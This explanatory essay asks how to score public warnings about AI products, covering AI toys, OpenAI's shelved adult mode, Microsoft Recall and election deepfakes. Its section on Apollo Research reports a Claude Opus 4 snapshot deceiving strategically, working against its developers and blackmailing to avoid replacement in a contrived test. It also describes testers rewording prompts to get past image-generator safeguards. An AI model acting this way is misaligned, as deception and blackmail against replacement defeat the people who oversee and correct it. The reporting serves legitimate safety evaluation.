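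The OECD's monitor, which gathers cases from news reports, does not always distinguish harms that have happened from harms that could happen. In November 2025, researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, got an AI teddy bear called Kumma to talk about sex and explain how to light a match. An AI-written entry in the monitor, *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), classifies this as an incident involving "direct harm to the health and safety of children", although the people talking to the bear were adult researchers. The entry also attributes the match instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the bear was running Mistral Large when it gave the instructions PIRG printed. The OECD notes that entries do not represent its official views, but a scorer who copied this one would record an injury when researchers had only tested the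 toy.

The monitor's conclusion about Grok's images was sounder, but it rested on weak evidence. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* infers that harm occurred from a European Union statement that the risks "may have" already had an actual impact. Much better evidence was available, including from women whose pictures users had altered.

The AI Incident Database is a separate public collection to which anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors group the reports that concern the same event. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched more than 700 incidents from the database and other sources for chatbot failures with a credible record of the conversation, and ended up with 68 harmful conversations. Damage to the reputation of the company running the chatbot was the main harm in almost 90% of the incidents they analysed. They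 counted only harms to companies, so the figure does not show how often users suffered. They also say their reliance on publicly reported failures probably influenced the figure.

A harm reaches a press-based record only if someone notices it, connects it with the product and tells a reporter, and the reporter thinks it worth publishing. A four-year-old may not realise that a toy's answer was strange. Parents may notice that a child has become withdrawn without suspecting the toy. An editor is more likely to run a story about ChatGPT than one about a plush toy from an unknown seller. Suppose 1 in 10 harms from a famous product becomes public, but only 1 in 200 from an obscure product. If the record shows 10 cases for each, the famous product has caused about 100 harms and the obscure one about 2,000.

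Campaign groups' own lists can have the same weaknesses. One list, kept by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American nonprofit, draws largely on press articles. EPIC's *Tracking of Real Algorithmic Harms in California as Enforcement Continues* (2025) lists a staged test, in which a Tesla hit a wall painted to look like a road, directly below a federal finding about Tesla driver-assistance software linked to hundreds of crashes. It labels both as physical and economic harm.

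Physical injuries from toys have a better source, because emergency rooms record them and the count doesn't depend on journalists. American emergency rooms treat at least 150,000 toy-related injuries a year among children aged 14 and under, including some deaths, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's annual toy safety report (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). But a nurse who records a swallowed battery has no reason to ask what the toy said, so these records are unlikely to show harm from a toy's conversation.

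### Hello Barbie and Mattel's deal with OpenAI

Hello Barbie, which Mattel released in 2015, was an early internet-connected talking doll. Murray and colleagues describe how a child held down the belt buckle and spoke, the doll sent the recording to a company server, and software there chose a reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. The doll could bring up something the child had said weeks earlier.

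The Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, now called Fairplay, urged Mattel before the launch to cancel the doll because it would record children's private conversations. The group was partly objecting to something Mattel intended the doll to do. Once the doll was on sale, Bluebox Security and the researcher Andrew Hay found that its app would connect a phone to any unsecured Wi-Fi network with "Barbie" in the name, and that its server was open to a known attack on encrypted connections. These flaws were hazards, but finding them did not establish that anyone had stolen a child's recordings. Mattel later withdrew the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

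The campaigners were therefore right that the doll put privacy at risk, but these findings are not enough to count their warning as a hit. Hello Barbie is also a poor guide to what today's toys might say, because its writers had approved every line. A toy with a language model can produce a new answer to any question, and the filters meant to keep those answers suitable sometimes fail.

In June 2025, Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI. Before there was a product to test, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, warned that toys with humanlike voices could damage children's social development and draw them away from playing with other children. Five months later, Mattel had still not announced a product, and it did not intend the first ones for children under 13, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). That December, Public Citizen's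 memo *Dangers posed by AI-powered toys* (Branch, 2025) still cited the partnership as a sign of where the toy industry was heading.

The warning was about what would happen if Mattel sold a talking toy for younger children, which it had not done at that point. A product for teenagers would not meet that condition. If Mattel never sells such a toy for younger children, the forecast cannot be judged right or wrong.

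### The Kumma tests

For the 2025 report, PIRG bought four toys with built-in chatbots. One, a small robot, could not stay online long enough to be tested. The others were Kumma, made by FoloToy of Singapore; Miko 3, a robot on wheels; and Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio that is unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name. The researchers tried short exchanges, then longer ones lasting ten minutes to an hour.

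In short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex, drugs and violence or refer the user to an adult, although Kumma often gave some information first. In longer conversations, Curio's rocket kept to its limits, and Miko 3 forgot most of what the user had said after a few prompts, so the conversation had little chance to escalate. Kumma, which ran on GPT-4o, discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced some that the researchers had not mentioned, including role play between teachers and students. It also said where to find knives, pills and matches. That August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations.

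Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. They also found faults without pushing the toys. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the short title of a shooting game meant for players aged 17 and over, and started talking about the game. This happened to several researchers, including when they had set the user's age to five. When a researcher told Miko 3 that they wanted to play with their friends, it sometimes started a nursery-rhyme video instead of saying goodbye. Children probably run into faults like these, though they are far less alarming than Kumma's answers.

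PIRG presents the quoted replies as a sample because the toys often answered the same question differently when asked again. The tests show what each toy could say, but not how often children would hear it.

Within days, FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI toys and was carrying out an internal safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. AFP later found the bear on FoloToy's website at the same price, now using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. When PIRG tested it again in December, Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The November tests were therefore right about the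 bear on sale at the time but don't describe its replacement.

### Exposed chats and new tests in 2026

PIRG tested these toys after they had gone on sale, so its findings were not pre-launch warnings. Neither was an advisory that Fairplay issued that month, at least for toys already in the shops. Rachel Franz, a programme director at Fairplay, told NPR that AI toys could invade children's privacy, create false trust and friendship, and displace time with other people. Fairplay's warning does count as pre-launch for any toy that reached the market in 2026, although it covers a whole category of product and gives no probability or deadline.

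In January, Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, concluded that AI toys create emotional attachment through deliberate design features and collect extensive data on children. Its testers used Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. The conclusion about attachment concerned the toys' design, which testers can observe, and did not settle how the attachment affects children.

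A Curio spokeswoman welcomed the work and said that using AI for children carries a heightened responsibility, while the makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not respond, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). Curio also backed clearer industry standards, including independent evaluation, CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports. In a survey of 1,004 parents of children aged eight and under, published with the assessment, 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one, and 80% were at least moderately concerned about hacking and other security risks. The 49% figure gives a rough idea of how many families might be affected, but a scorer should not count the 80% figure as evidence of harm, because it measures worry.

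Stronger evidence on privacy came the same month. WIRED reported that the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis had found that anyone with a Gmail account could log in to Bondu's web console and read its toys' conversations with children. The console exposed more than 50,000 transcripts. Bondu said it had fixed the problem within hours and had found no evidence that anyone but the researchers had looked at the transcripts.

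In November 2026 PIRG tested seven toys. Daily Voice reports in *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told users where to find dangerous objects, and that their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that another toy took photographs even though the researchers had turned on a setting to prevent it. Miko 3 had improved since the year before. It protested less when users ended a conversation, and parents could now switch off its chatbot completely.

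Two of the seven toys failed, or about 29%. Even if PIRG had picked the toys at random, a sample this small would be consistent with a failure rate anywhere from 4% to 71% among all AI toys.

Two other groups found similar faults. NBC News got a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, to describe gang rape and executions from history. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) covers these results, but its headline calls the tests "incidents". *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting, says that a plush bunny tested by the British group Alliance 4 Children suggested a child could consent to being touched for pleasure. Amazon removed the bunny, but the group said it was back after 48 hours, sold by a different retailer.

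### The letter to Amazon and eBay

On 23 November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts sent a letter asking Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop* (Verghese, 2026), Fairplay's announcement of the letter, gives their reasons.

Some of these are observations anyone could check at the time. The coalition reported more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, most of them from little-known sellers. Many had "for kids 3+" in the title but an age setting of 16 to 18. One toy bunny for children aged three and over connected to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13.

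Other statements go further than the evidence. According to the announcement, AI toys have "engaged young children in sexual conversations" and told children where to find knives. The published conversations come from adult testers, some of whom had set the toy up for a young user. Children may well have had similar conversations, but tests by adults can't establish that. The coalition also says that the toys form unhealthy attachments with children, while accepting that it is too soon to know their long-term effects. Both claims could be true if "unhealthy" describes the kind of bond and not its consequences, but then nobody has yet shown that the bond does damage.

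In their first replies, Amazon said it had removed the products named in the Guardian's story while it reviewed the claims, and eBay said it continually evaluated its policies. Britain's business department said it was already investigating the toys. There had been no reports of a regulator finding that a specific toy broke a safety rule.

Both retailers then went much further. By 2 December Amazon had removed most children's AI toys from its American site and said that brands selling them must get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares this to the screening Amazon might use for fire extinguishers and life jackets. On 4 December eBay imposed a worldwide ban on children's toys that connect to a companion chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*). Amazon's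 removals covered only the United States and Canada.

The two decisions are weak evidence that AI toys are unsafe, although Franz argued in a statement published by Verghese (2026) in *Breaking News* that they show this. The retailers had the same test results as everyone else, and they also faced bad publicity and two state bans about to take effect. Amazon removed Miko's toys too, although PIRG had just found Miko 3 improved. Miko told Newsweek that PIRG had named it the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails, and that it did better than leading general-purpose models on Miko's own child-safety tests. Walmart said it already blocked AI toys for children that did not meet its certification requirements.

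### Privacy, content and development

The warnings named three different harms, and the evidence for each has reached a different stage.

| Harm | Strongest evidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Strangers could read real children's chats with Bondu toys | An incident, if exposure alone counts |
| Unsuitable content | Several toys failed adults' tests in 2025 and 2026 | A confirmed hazard, with test results only |
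| Damage to attachment or development | Young children form bonds with AI toys | Too early to judge, with no adequate study |

It is difficult to decide whether exposing private data is a harm when nobody is known to have misused the data. It seems reasonable to count it as one, because the OECD's definition includes harm to legal rights, and two strangers did see private conversations that children had with their toys. A scorer should mark a privacy warning as right about the kind of harm and record the harm as small so far. The scorer would need separate evidence to confirm a warning that criminals would use the recordings to clone children's voices, a risk PIRG raised in 2025.

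The missing evidence on unsuitable content may already exist. Curio, for example, says it keeps transcripts for 90 days so that parents can read them. With parents' permission, an independent researcher could take a random sample and count how often a toy gives a child an unsuitable answer. A scorer could learn far more from that count than from another adult tester's worst conversation, and the problem might turn out to be rarer or more common than people would expect from the headlines.

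The evidence that AI toys harm children's development is the weakest. A University of Cambridge study from March 2026, for the Childhood Trust, found that young children formed emotional bonds with AI toys but found no evidence of developmental benefits, according to Bot Mutiny. Children also grow attached to ordinary teddy bears, though, and a lack of proven benefits doesn't establish harm. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein, who later signed the letter, told a US Senate committee that bots interfering with a young child's bond with caregivers would have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences". His reasoning draws on theories of how children attach to caregivers. It is a serious reason for research, but a scorer can't use it to determine how large the damage would be or when it would appear.

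### Who has to prove what

The coalition's central argument is that AI toys "should be shown to be safe before they reach children". This is a demand about the burden of proof, not a forecast. Franz's related claim, that nobody has proved any AI toy safe and beneficial, describes the evidence in November 2026, so it would still be accurate even if every toy later turned out to be harmless.

No adequate study has examined how talking AI toys affect children's development, so whether they can be sold depends on who has the burden of proof. They can be sold if critics must prove harm, but not if makers must prove safety. The choice of rule doesn't change how likely the toys are to harm development.

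American law already puts this burden on toymakers for physical dangers. An outside laboratory must test children's products, sometimes against exact standards. For example, a part counts as a choking hazard for children under three if it fits inside a tube 2.25 inches long and 1.25 inches wide. The coalition wants independent testing to also cover psychological, developmental and privacy harms, but its announcement sets no pass mark for any of them.

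A pass mark for conversation would have to allow for some uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory holds 1,000 varied conversations with a toy and passes it if it says nothing unsuitable. A toy that fails in 0.3% of conversations would still pass about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). If 100,000 children each had one conversation a day with such a toy, about 300 would get an unsuitable answer every day. The result would also apply only to the model tested, and as the coalition points out, a company can change the model remotely at any time.

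Developmental safety is even harder to show in advance, because researchers can't measure a toy's effect on children who have never used one. A complete halt until someone proves the toys are safe could therefore prevent the studies needed to prove it, unless it allowed supervised trials. California's four-year ban on certain chatbot toys for under-16s starts on 1 January 2027, and New York's five-year ban on those for children aged 12 and under starts on 22 February. Many families will still have toys they bought earlier. Researchers could start following children who have these toys now, along with similar children who don't, and have several years of results before either ban ends.

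## Warnings that stopped or changed a launch

Amazon and eBay removed AI toys before anyone had established how the toys affect children. If the warnings were right, the removals prevented some harm, but also some of the evidence that would have confirmed the warnings. Flood forecasters rarely have this problem, because the river rises whether or not people evacuate. A company that acts on a warning about its own product can prevent the predicted harm entirely, so nobody can observe whether it would have occurred.

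### How cancelled launches distort the score

Suppose a group warns about 20 launches. Companies cancel 10 and go ahead with the other 10, and the harm the group named follows 6 of the launches that went ahead. The group's precision depends on how the scorer counts the cancelled launches.

| Treatment of the 10 cancelled launches | Precision |
|---|---|
| False alarms | 6 / 20 = 30% |
| Hits | 16 / 20 = 80% |
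| Void | 6 / 10 = 60% |

Counting warnings that stopped or changed a launch as false alarms lowers a group's score each time it convinces a company. But the group would get credit for any warning a company acted on if these counted as hits, even a groundless one that frightened cautious managers.

Treating warnings about cancelled products as void is fairer, but it can still mislead. Companies are probably more likely to cancel when a warning is well supported, so the group may have had its weakest cases against the 10 products that launched. If 9 of the 10 cancelled products would have done the predicted harm, the group's true precision was 15 out of 20, or 75%. The bias could also run the other way if companies mostly cancel products they care little about.

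The true precision lies between 30% and 80%, whatever the cancelled products would have done. A published record should therefore give the number of void forecasts beside the precision, because "60%, with half the forecasts void" is a much weaker claim than "60%".

### Recovering some of the evidence

Voiding the main forecast is the first of four partial remedies. The other three involve looking for evidence that is still available after a launch is cancelled. Suppose the company in the earlier example had cancelled its talking tutor after the charity's letter.

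A scorer can test the intermediate claims. The charity's forecast required at least that the tutor would give children dangerous diet advice in ordinary use and that a child would come to harm by following it. If the charity gave the first a 50% chance, and the second a 40% chance given the first, its overall forecast was 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Tests on the unreleased tutor could settle whether it gave such advice. If it did, the forecast would rise to 40% and the charity would deserve credit for having suspected the fault, but the claim that a child would come to harm would remain untested.

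A scorer can also look at similar products that did launch. If a rival's tutor gives the same advice and children end up in hospital, the charity's forecast is more likely to have been right. This comparison is weaker when the products differ. A rival with older pupils or a stricter filter may cause less harm even if the charity was right about the tutor it warned against.

If the company fixes the product instead of cancelling it, someone can run the same tests on it before and after the fix. A large improvement shows that the fault was real and that the company could remove it, but not that the fault would have hurt anyone.

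None of this shows that the warning caused the decision. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 campaigns against algorithms, in fields from hiring to policing, and reports that organisations abandoned 24 of the systems. Johnson and colleagues worked from public documents, and they suspect that some organisations had unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or financial projections. Most of the abandoned systems were already in use, so evidence of harm could accumulate before organisations dropped them. The 24 out of 40 also does not measure how often campaigns succeed, because Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly for how well the public record documented them.

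A scorer can at least check whether the decision came soon after the warning, whether the changes match the group's complaints, what reason the company gave, and who else was pressing for the same thing.

### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced its wellbeing council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The announcement surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. The company planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video.

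When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, all its members reportedly objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would inevitably get around the protections. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The council had eight members, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

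The public knows these objections only through unnamed sources, so a scorer cannot record their exact wording. But the reports are specific enough for the scorer to separate three claims.

| Claim | What could test it without a launch | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minors would get in | Error rates of the age check | Well supported, though nobody knows how many would have used it |
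| Erotic chats could cause unhealthy dependence | Studies of similar chatbots | Unsettled |
| The feature could contribute to suicides | Very little | Void |

OpenAI uses software to estimate each user's age. The Decoder reports that the software at times misjudged about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million minors would have been misjudged as adults. Far fewer would have looked for erotica, but if one in twenty had, that would be 600,000 children. The council had reportedly expected minors to find ways around the protections, but those misjudged as adults would not have needed to. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof, conceding that some minors would have gained access to erotica.

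Later reports gave a figure of about 10%, but this does not mean the check had improved. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes it as the share of all users, not only minors, whom the software could misclassify. If 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, a 12% error rate among minors lets 12 of them through. A 10% error rate among all users means 100 mistakes, and most could be adults mistaken for children, which is annoying but much less dangerous.

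This claim can also still be tested, because OpenAI has been rolling out age prediction worldwide since January 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. An outside evaluator could measure the software's errors even if no erotica is available. In the nearest published test, Common Sense Media found that the version for 13- to 17-year-olds behaved much like its predecessor, even though OpenAI had promised stronger protections, according to Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. That finding weakens confidence in the protections for teenagers whom the software identifies correctly, but it doesn't show how many teenagers the software misses.

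Researchers could study dependence in similar products. Fortune (2025) names Character.ai and Replika, which sell companionship, and xAI's companion mode for Grok, which includes a highly sexualised anime character. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) cites a survey in which about one in five American adults said they had used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner. Researchers would therefore have plenty of people to follow, but the survey doesn't show that the chatbots harmed them. As with talking toys, the users may have been lonelier than other people to begin with.

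A second comparison is with ChatGPT without erotica. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that the chatbot had contributed to users' deaths. These allegations make the council's fear more plausible, but a death after the launch of adult mode would not by itself have shown that erotica was to blame. Engadget wrote that the council's concerns "appear to have been well-founded", which is fair for the concern about the age check but too strong for the one about dependence.

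The council's warning was not enough by itself to stop the launch, because OpenAI told the members it would go ahead despite their concerns. When the company delayed the feature in early March, it said it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, and that adult mode was still coming. The Wall Street Journal then made the council's objections public. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

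OpenAI was under other pressures by then. The Next Web reports that engineers found models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, and that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. Axios adds that the flood of sexualised images from Grok had alarmed investors. The harm that consumer groups had predicted from Grok therefore seems to have helped stop OpenAI's erotic chatbot. OpenAI was also dropping other projects that executives called "side quests", including its Sora video app, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

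The council's warning probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve the product, but the public record doesn't show how much. The best evidence is that OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, which is close to what the council had been worried about. Staff had raised the same concern, though, and a company that has lost interest in a product for commercial reasons may prefer to cite research.

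As of September, the feature had no release date, but OpenAI had not ruled it out, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper. The council's forecast would apply again only if OpenAI released a version similar to the plan the members saw. A version that checked identity documents would need a new forecast.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

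The adult-mode warning concerned a feature nobody outside OpenAI could try, but Apollo Research had tested the model it warned about. Anthropic hired Apollo in 2025 to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a copy saved partway through training. Apollo gave the model a goal and instructions that invited it to reason strategically, then checked whether it would deceive people or work against its developers.

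Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, quotes Apollo's summary. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot internally or publicly.

Apollo's claims were narrower than that advice suggests. It did not believe the snapshot could cause catastrophic harm when it schemed, and thought the snapshot's attempts to undermine its developers would probably have failed in practice. It also found the snapshot worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier versions of Claude were. Apollo reported a hazard and recommended a decision. It only implied a forecast that the snapshot, if deployed, would deceive people in real situations where deception served its goal.

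That forecast can't be checked against the public launch, because Anthropic released a later version in May 2025 than the one Apollo tested. Anthropic also reviewed how people inside and outside the company had used snapshots in pilots, and found no sign of dangerous hidden goals. That finding is relevant to Apollo's warning about internal use only if the pilots included the snapshot Apollo tested.

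Anthropic said Apollo's finding about the snapshot itself largely matched what its own staff had seen, but the two organisations placed different weight on the cause. Anthropic thought the snapshot's main problem was that it obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users talk to it. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests, and never used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic said this accounted for most of the result but not all, and still called the increase over the previous model "highly concerning".

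The distinction affects who is at risk. A model that schemes when told to is dangerous mainly when someone gives it bad instructions, while one that schemes without being told to could harm a business that had done nothing wrong. A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations by running each of Apollo's scenarios twice on the same snapshot, once with the "at any cost" instruction and once with an ordinary prompt. If the deception almost disappeared under the ordinary prompt, Anthropic's explanation would be right.

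Anthropic retrained the model several times to make it less likely to follow harmful instructions, in part by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. The company concluded that the problem was "largely mitigated".

The obvious check was for Apollo to repeat its tests on the finished model, but Anthropic stated that it had no results from those tests for the final version. Anthropic instead used similar scenarios of its own and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. Apollo later examined the released model in a joint study with OpenAI, published in September 2025, which found covert behaviour in models from several companies. That study used different tests, so it can't show what the fixes achieved.

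A repeat would not have needed to be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the snapshot had deceived in 40 of 100 runs and the final model in 15 of 100:

drop = 40% − 15% = 25 percentage points

standard error = √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) = 6.1 percentage points

95% range = 25 ± (1.96 × 6.1) = about 13 to 37 percentage points

Two hundred runs would have been enough to show that the drop was real, but not to measure it precisely. The final model's 15% would also need to be compared with older models' results on the same tests, because a model can improve a lot on a very bad snapshot and still be worse than its predecessors.

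Anthropic's own results suggest that some of the problem remained. The company judged the final model about as likely to misbehave overall as earlier models, but found that extreme acts of self-preservation, while rare and hard to provoke, were more common than before. In one contrived test where the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement, it used blackmail in 84% of runs.

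Apollo's influence on the launch is hard to separate from Anthropic's own work. The company had noticed the same behaviour and was going to keep training an early snapshot anyway. The warning may have added urgency, and publishing it let others ask whether the fixes had worked. Apollo should not get credit for the stricter safeguards that accompanied the release, although Fortune described them and Apollo's advice in the same article. Anthropic adopted the safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

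### Microsoft Recall

In 2024, security researchers gave a warning about Microsoft's Recall that was easier to check, because they showed the attack working. Recall saves a screenshot every few seconds and uses AI to make what the user has seen searchable. Microsoft had announced it on 20 May for a new range of Windows laptops due on 18 June.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had once worked for Microsoft, got an early version running before the release. He found that Recall kept the text from the screenshots in an ordinary database file, readable whenever the user was logged in. Malicious software could copy months of messages and browsing at once. He tried this on his own machine with a common data-stealing program. Microsoft's security software detected the program but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, by which time the program had already copied the Recall data. Another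 researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a free tool called TotalRecall that extracted the data automatically.

On 7 June Microsoft announced that it would leave Recall off unless users turned it on, encrypt the database, and require users to prove their identity before searching it. Six days later it removed Recall from the laptops' launch and said volunteer testers would get it first. In November they received a redesigned version that kept the sensitive data in a protected part of the computer's memory and processor. The general release followed in April 2025.

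The claim that a thief could easily copy the database was right about the version the researchers tested. The forecast that criminals would exploit it on a large scale can't be judged, because that version never reached the public. Beaumont's experiment made the forecast more credible by confirming one of the steps it depended on, but it could not show how many criminals would have tried.

Recall also allows the clearest comparison between versions. When Beaumont examined the 2025 release, he found that Microsoft had put serious work into security and that the database was now encrypted. He also found that, after setup, a PIN was enough to open Recall, so a partner or housemate who knew the PIN could browse the user's history. Encryption also does not stop a program that waits until the user has unlocked the data. Microsoft said it limits such attempts by ending each session after a period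 of time.

Critics also objected that Recall would save passwords and bank details, and this problem remained after the redesign. Microsoft added a filter meant to recognise sensitive information, but in December 2024 Tom's Hardware found that the filter in the test version missed card numbers typed into a text file and a Social Security number in a loan form. In August 2025 The Register found that the released version still sometimes saved card numbers and passwords. Because Microsoft launched Recall with this fault, warnings about it are not void, though so far the tests confirm only a hazard, not harm to users.

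Making Recall optional also complicates the comparison. If only one laptop owner in ten turns it on, the same fault exposes a tenth as many people. A low number of thefts after 2025 could therefore be due to better encryption or to fewer users, and a scorer could not tell which without knowing how many people use Recall.

There is stronger evidence that the researchers changed the product than there is for the OpenAI council or Apollo. Microsoft acted within days of their findings, and the encryption and identity check it added addressed the specific flaw they had shown. But political pressure may explain why it moved so quickly. In April a US government review board had severely criticised Microsoft's security culture, and in May its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff to put security ahead of new features. Its president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about its security failures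 on the day it postponed Recall.

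## False alarms, overstated harms and warnings not yet due

OpenAI and Microsoft changed their plans, so some warnings about their products were never fully tested. But most products come out, and sometimes the predicted harm doesn't follow. A warning can fail in four ways, shown here with versions of the charity's letter about the talking tutor.

| How the warning fails | Example | Evidence the verdict needs |
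|---|---|---|
| The harm never came | No child needs treatment | A search thorough enough to have found such cases |
| The harm was much smaller | The charity predicted thousands of cases and doctors see three | A count, and a size to compare it with |
| Something else caused the harm | Children fall ill from diets they found on social media | A comparison with children who never used the tutor |
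| The warning had no date | The charity said only that children would fall ill one day | The wording is enough, since no amount of waiting can refute it |

Scorers can easily reach the first verdict too soon, because a harm that nobody found looks the same as a harm that never happened. Suppose the tutor's advice harms 1 child in 10,000, and researchers follow 5,000 children who use it:

chance of seeing no cases = (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 = about 61%

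The researchers would need to follow about 30,000 children to bring that chance down to 5%.

The four failures also affect the record differently. A warning counts as a false alarm if the harm never came or if the product played no part in it, as in the case of the children who fell ill. An overstated warning still counts as a hit but scores poorly on the size of the harm. An undated warning stays open and doesn't count toward the precision figure until the harm occurs.

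### Warnings before the 2024 elections

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, just as convincing image and voice generators became cheap. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collect predictions from that time, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Such phrases are too vague to score. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which later estimated the number of Grok's sexualised images, tested the tools, so its warnings were more specific.

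In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) gave 40 prompts to each of four image generators. Half the prompts asked for compromising pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and half for false evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation. The testers tried each prompt in plain words and then reworded it to get around the safeguards. They got a realistic, misleading image in 41% of the 160 runs and in 59% of those with voting prompts, which implies about 24% for the candidate prompts. ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every candidate picture. A run counted toward the 41% if either version of the prompt produced such an image, so the figure measures how often a determined user could get one, not how often ordinary requests did.

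Two months later, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested six voice-cloning tools with five false statements in the voices of eight politicians. *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) reports that 193 of the 240 recordings (80%) were convincing. Only ElevenLabs blocked American and British politicians' voices, and it still allowed clones of European Union politicians. CCDH also retested Midjourney, an image generator whose maker had promised to block pictures of Biden and Trump before the vote. Midjourney still produced misleading images of them in half of the tests, according to CCDH's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024).

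The public could already use all of these tools, so CCDH was warning about an election rather than a launch. Its tests confirmed a hazard. In its May report, CCDH forecast that people "can, and will" exploit voice cloning "in this election cycle" unless someone took urgent action. The deadline makes this forecast better than most warnings, but one fake recording would be enough to make it true. The same report describes several that had already circulated, including a January robocall in which a clone of Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote.

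A clearer pre-launch warning concerned Sora, OpenAI's video generator. When OpenAI announced it in February 2024, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the New York Times that he was terrified such technology would sway a close election. OpenAI did not release Sora to the public until December, a month after the US election, so the warning cannot be judged as a forecast of Sora's effect on that election.

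The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gave a more restrained warning before the British election in July. Its researchers cautioned against fears that AI would directly change the result, but urged regulators to act against attempts to mislead voters and erode trust, according to Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024). TechInformed reports that they had found signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections (17%) since January 2023. They also warned of two wider dangers, more polarised public debate and harassment through deepfakes.

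### What researchers found after the votes

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they report that the makers of 39 did not intend to deceive anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception in a year of elections worldwide.

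They then estimated that making each deceptive item without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. People were already making deceptive material without AI. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the American election, found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, seven times as often as AI-generated material. Microsoft's analysts reported in August 2024 that many groups running influence campaigns had gone back to simple edits and false captions, according to the Atlantic Council (2024).

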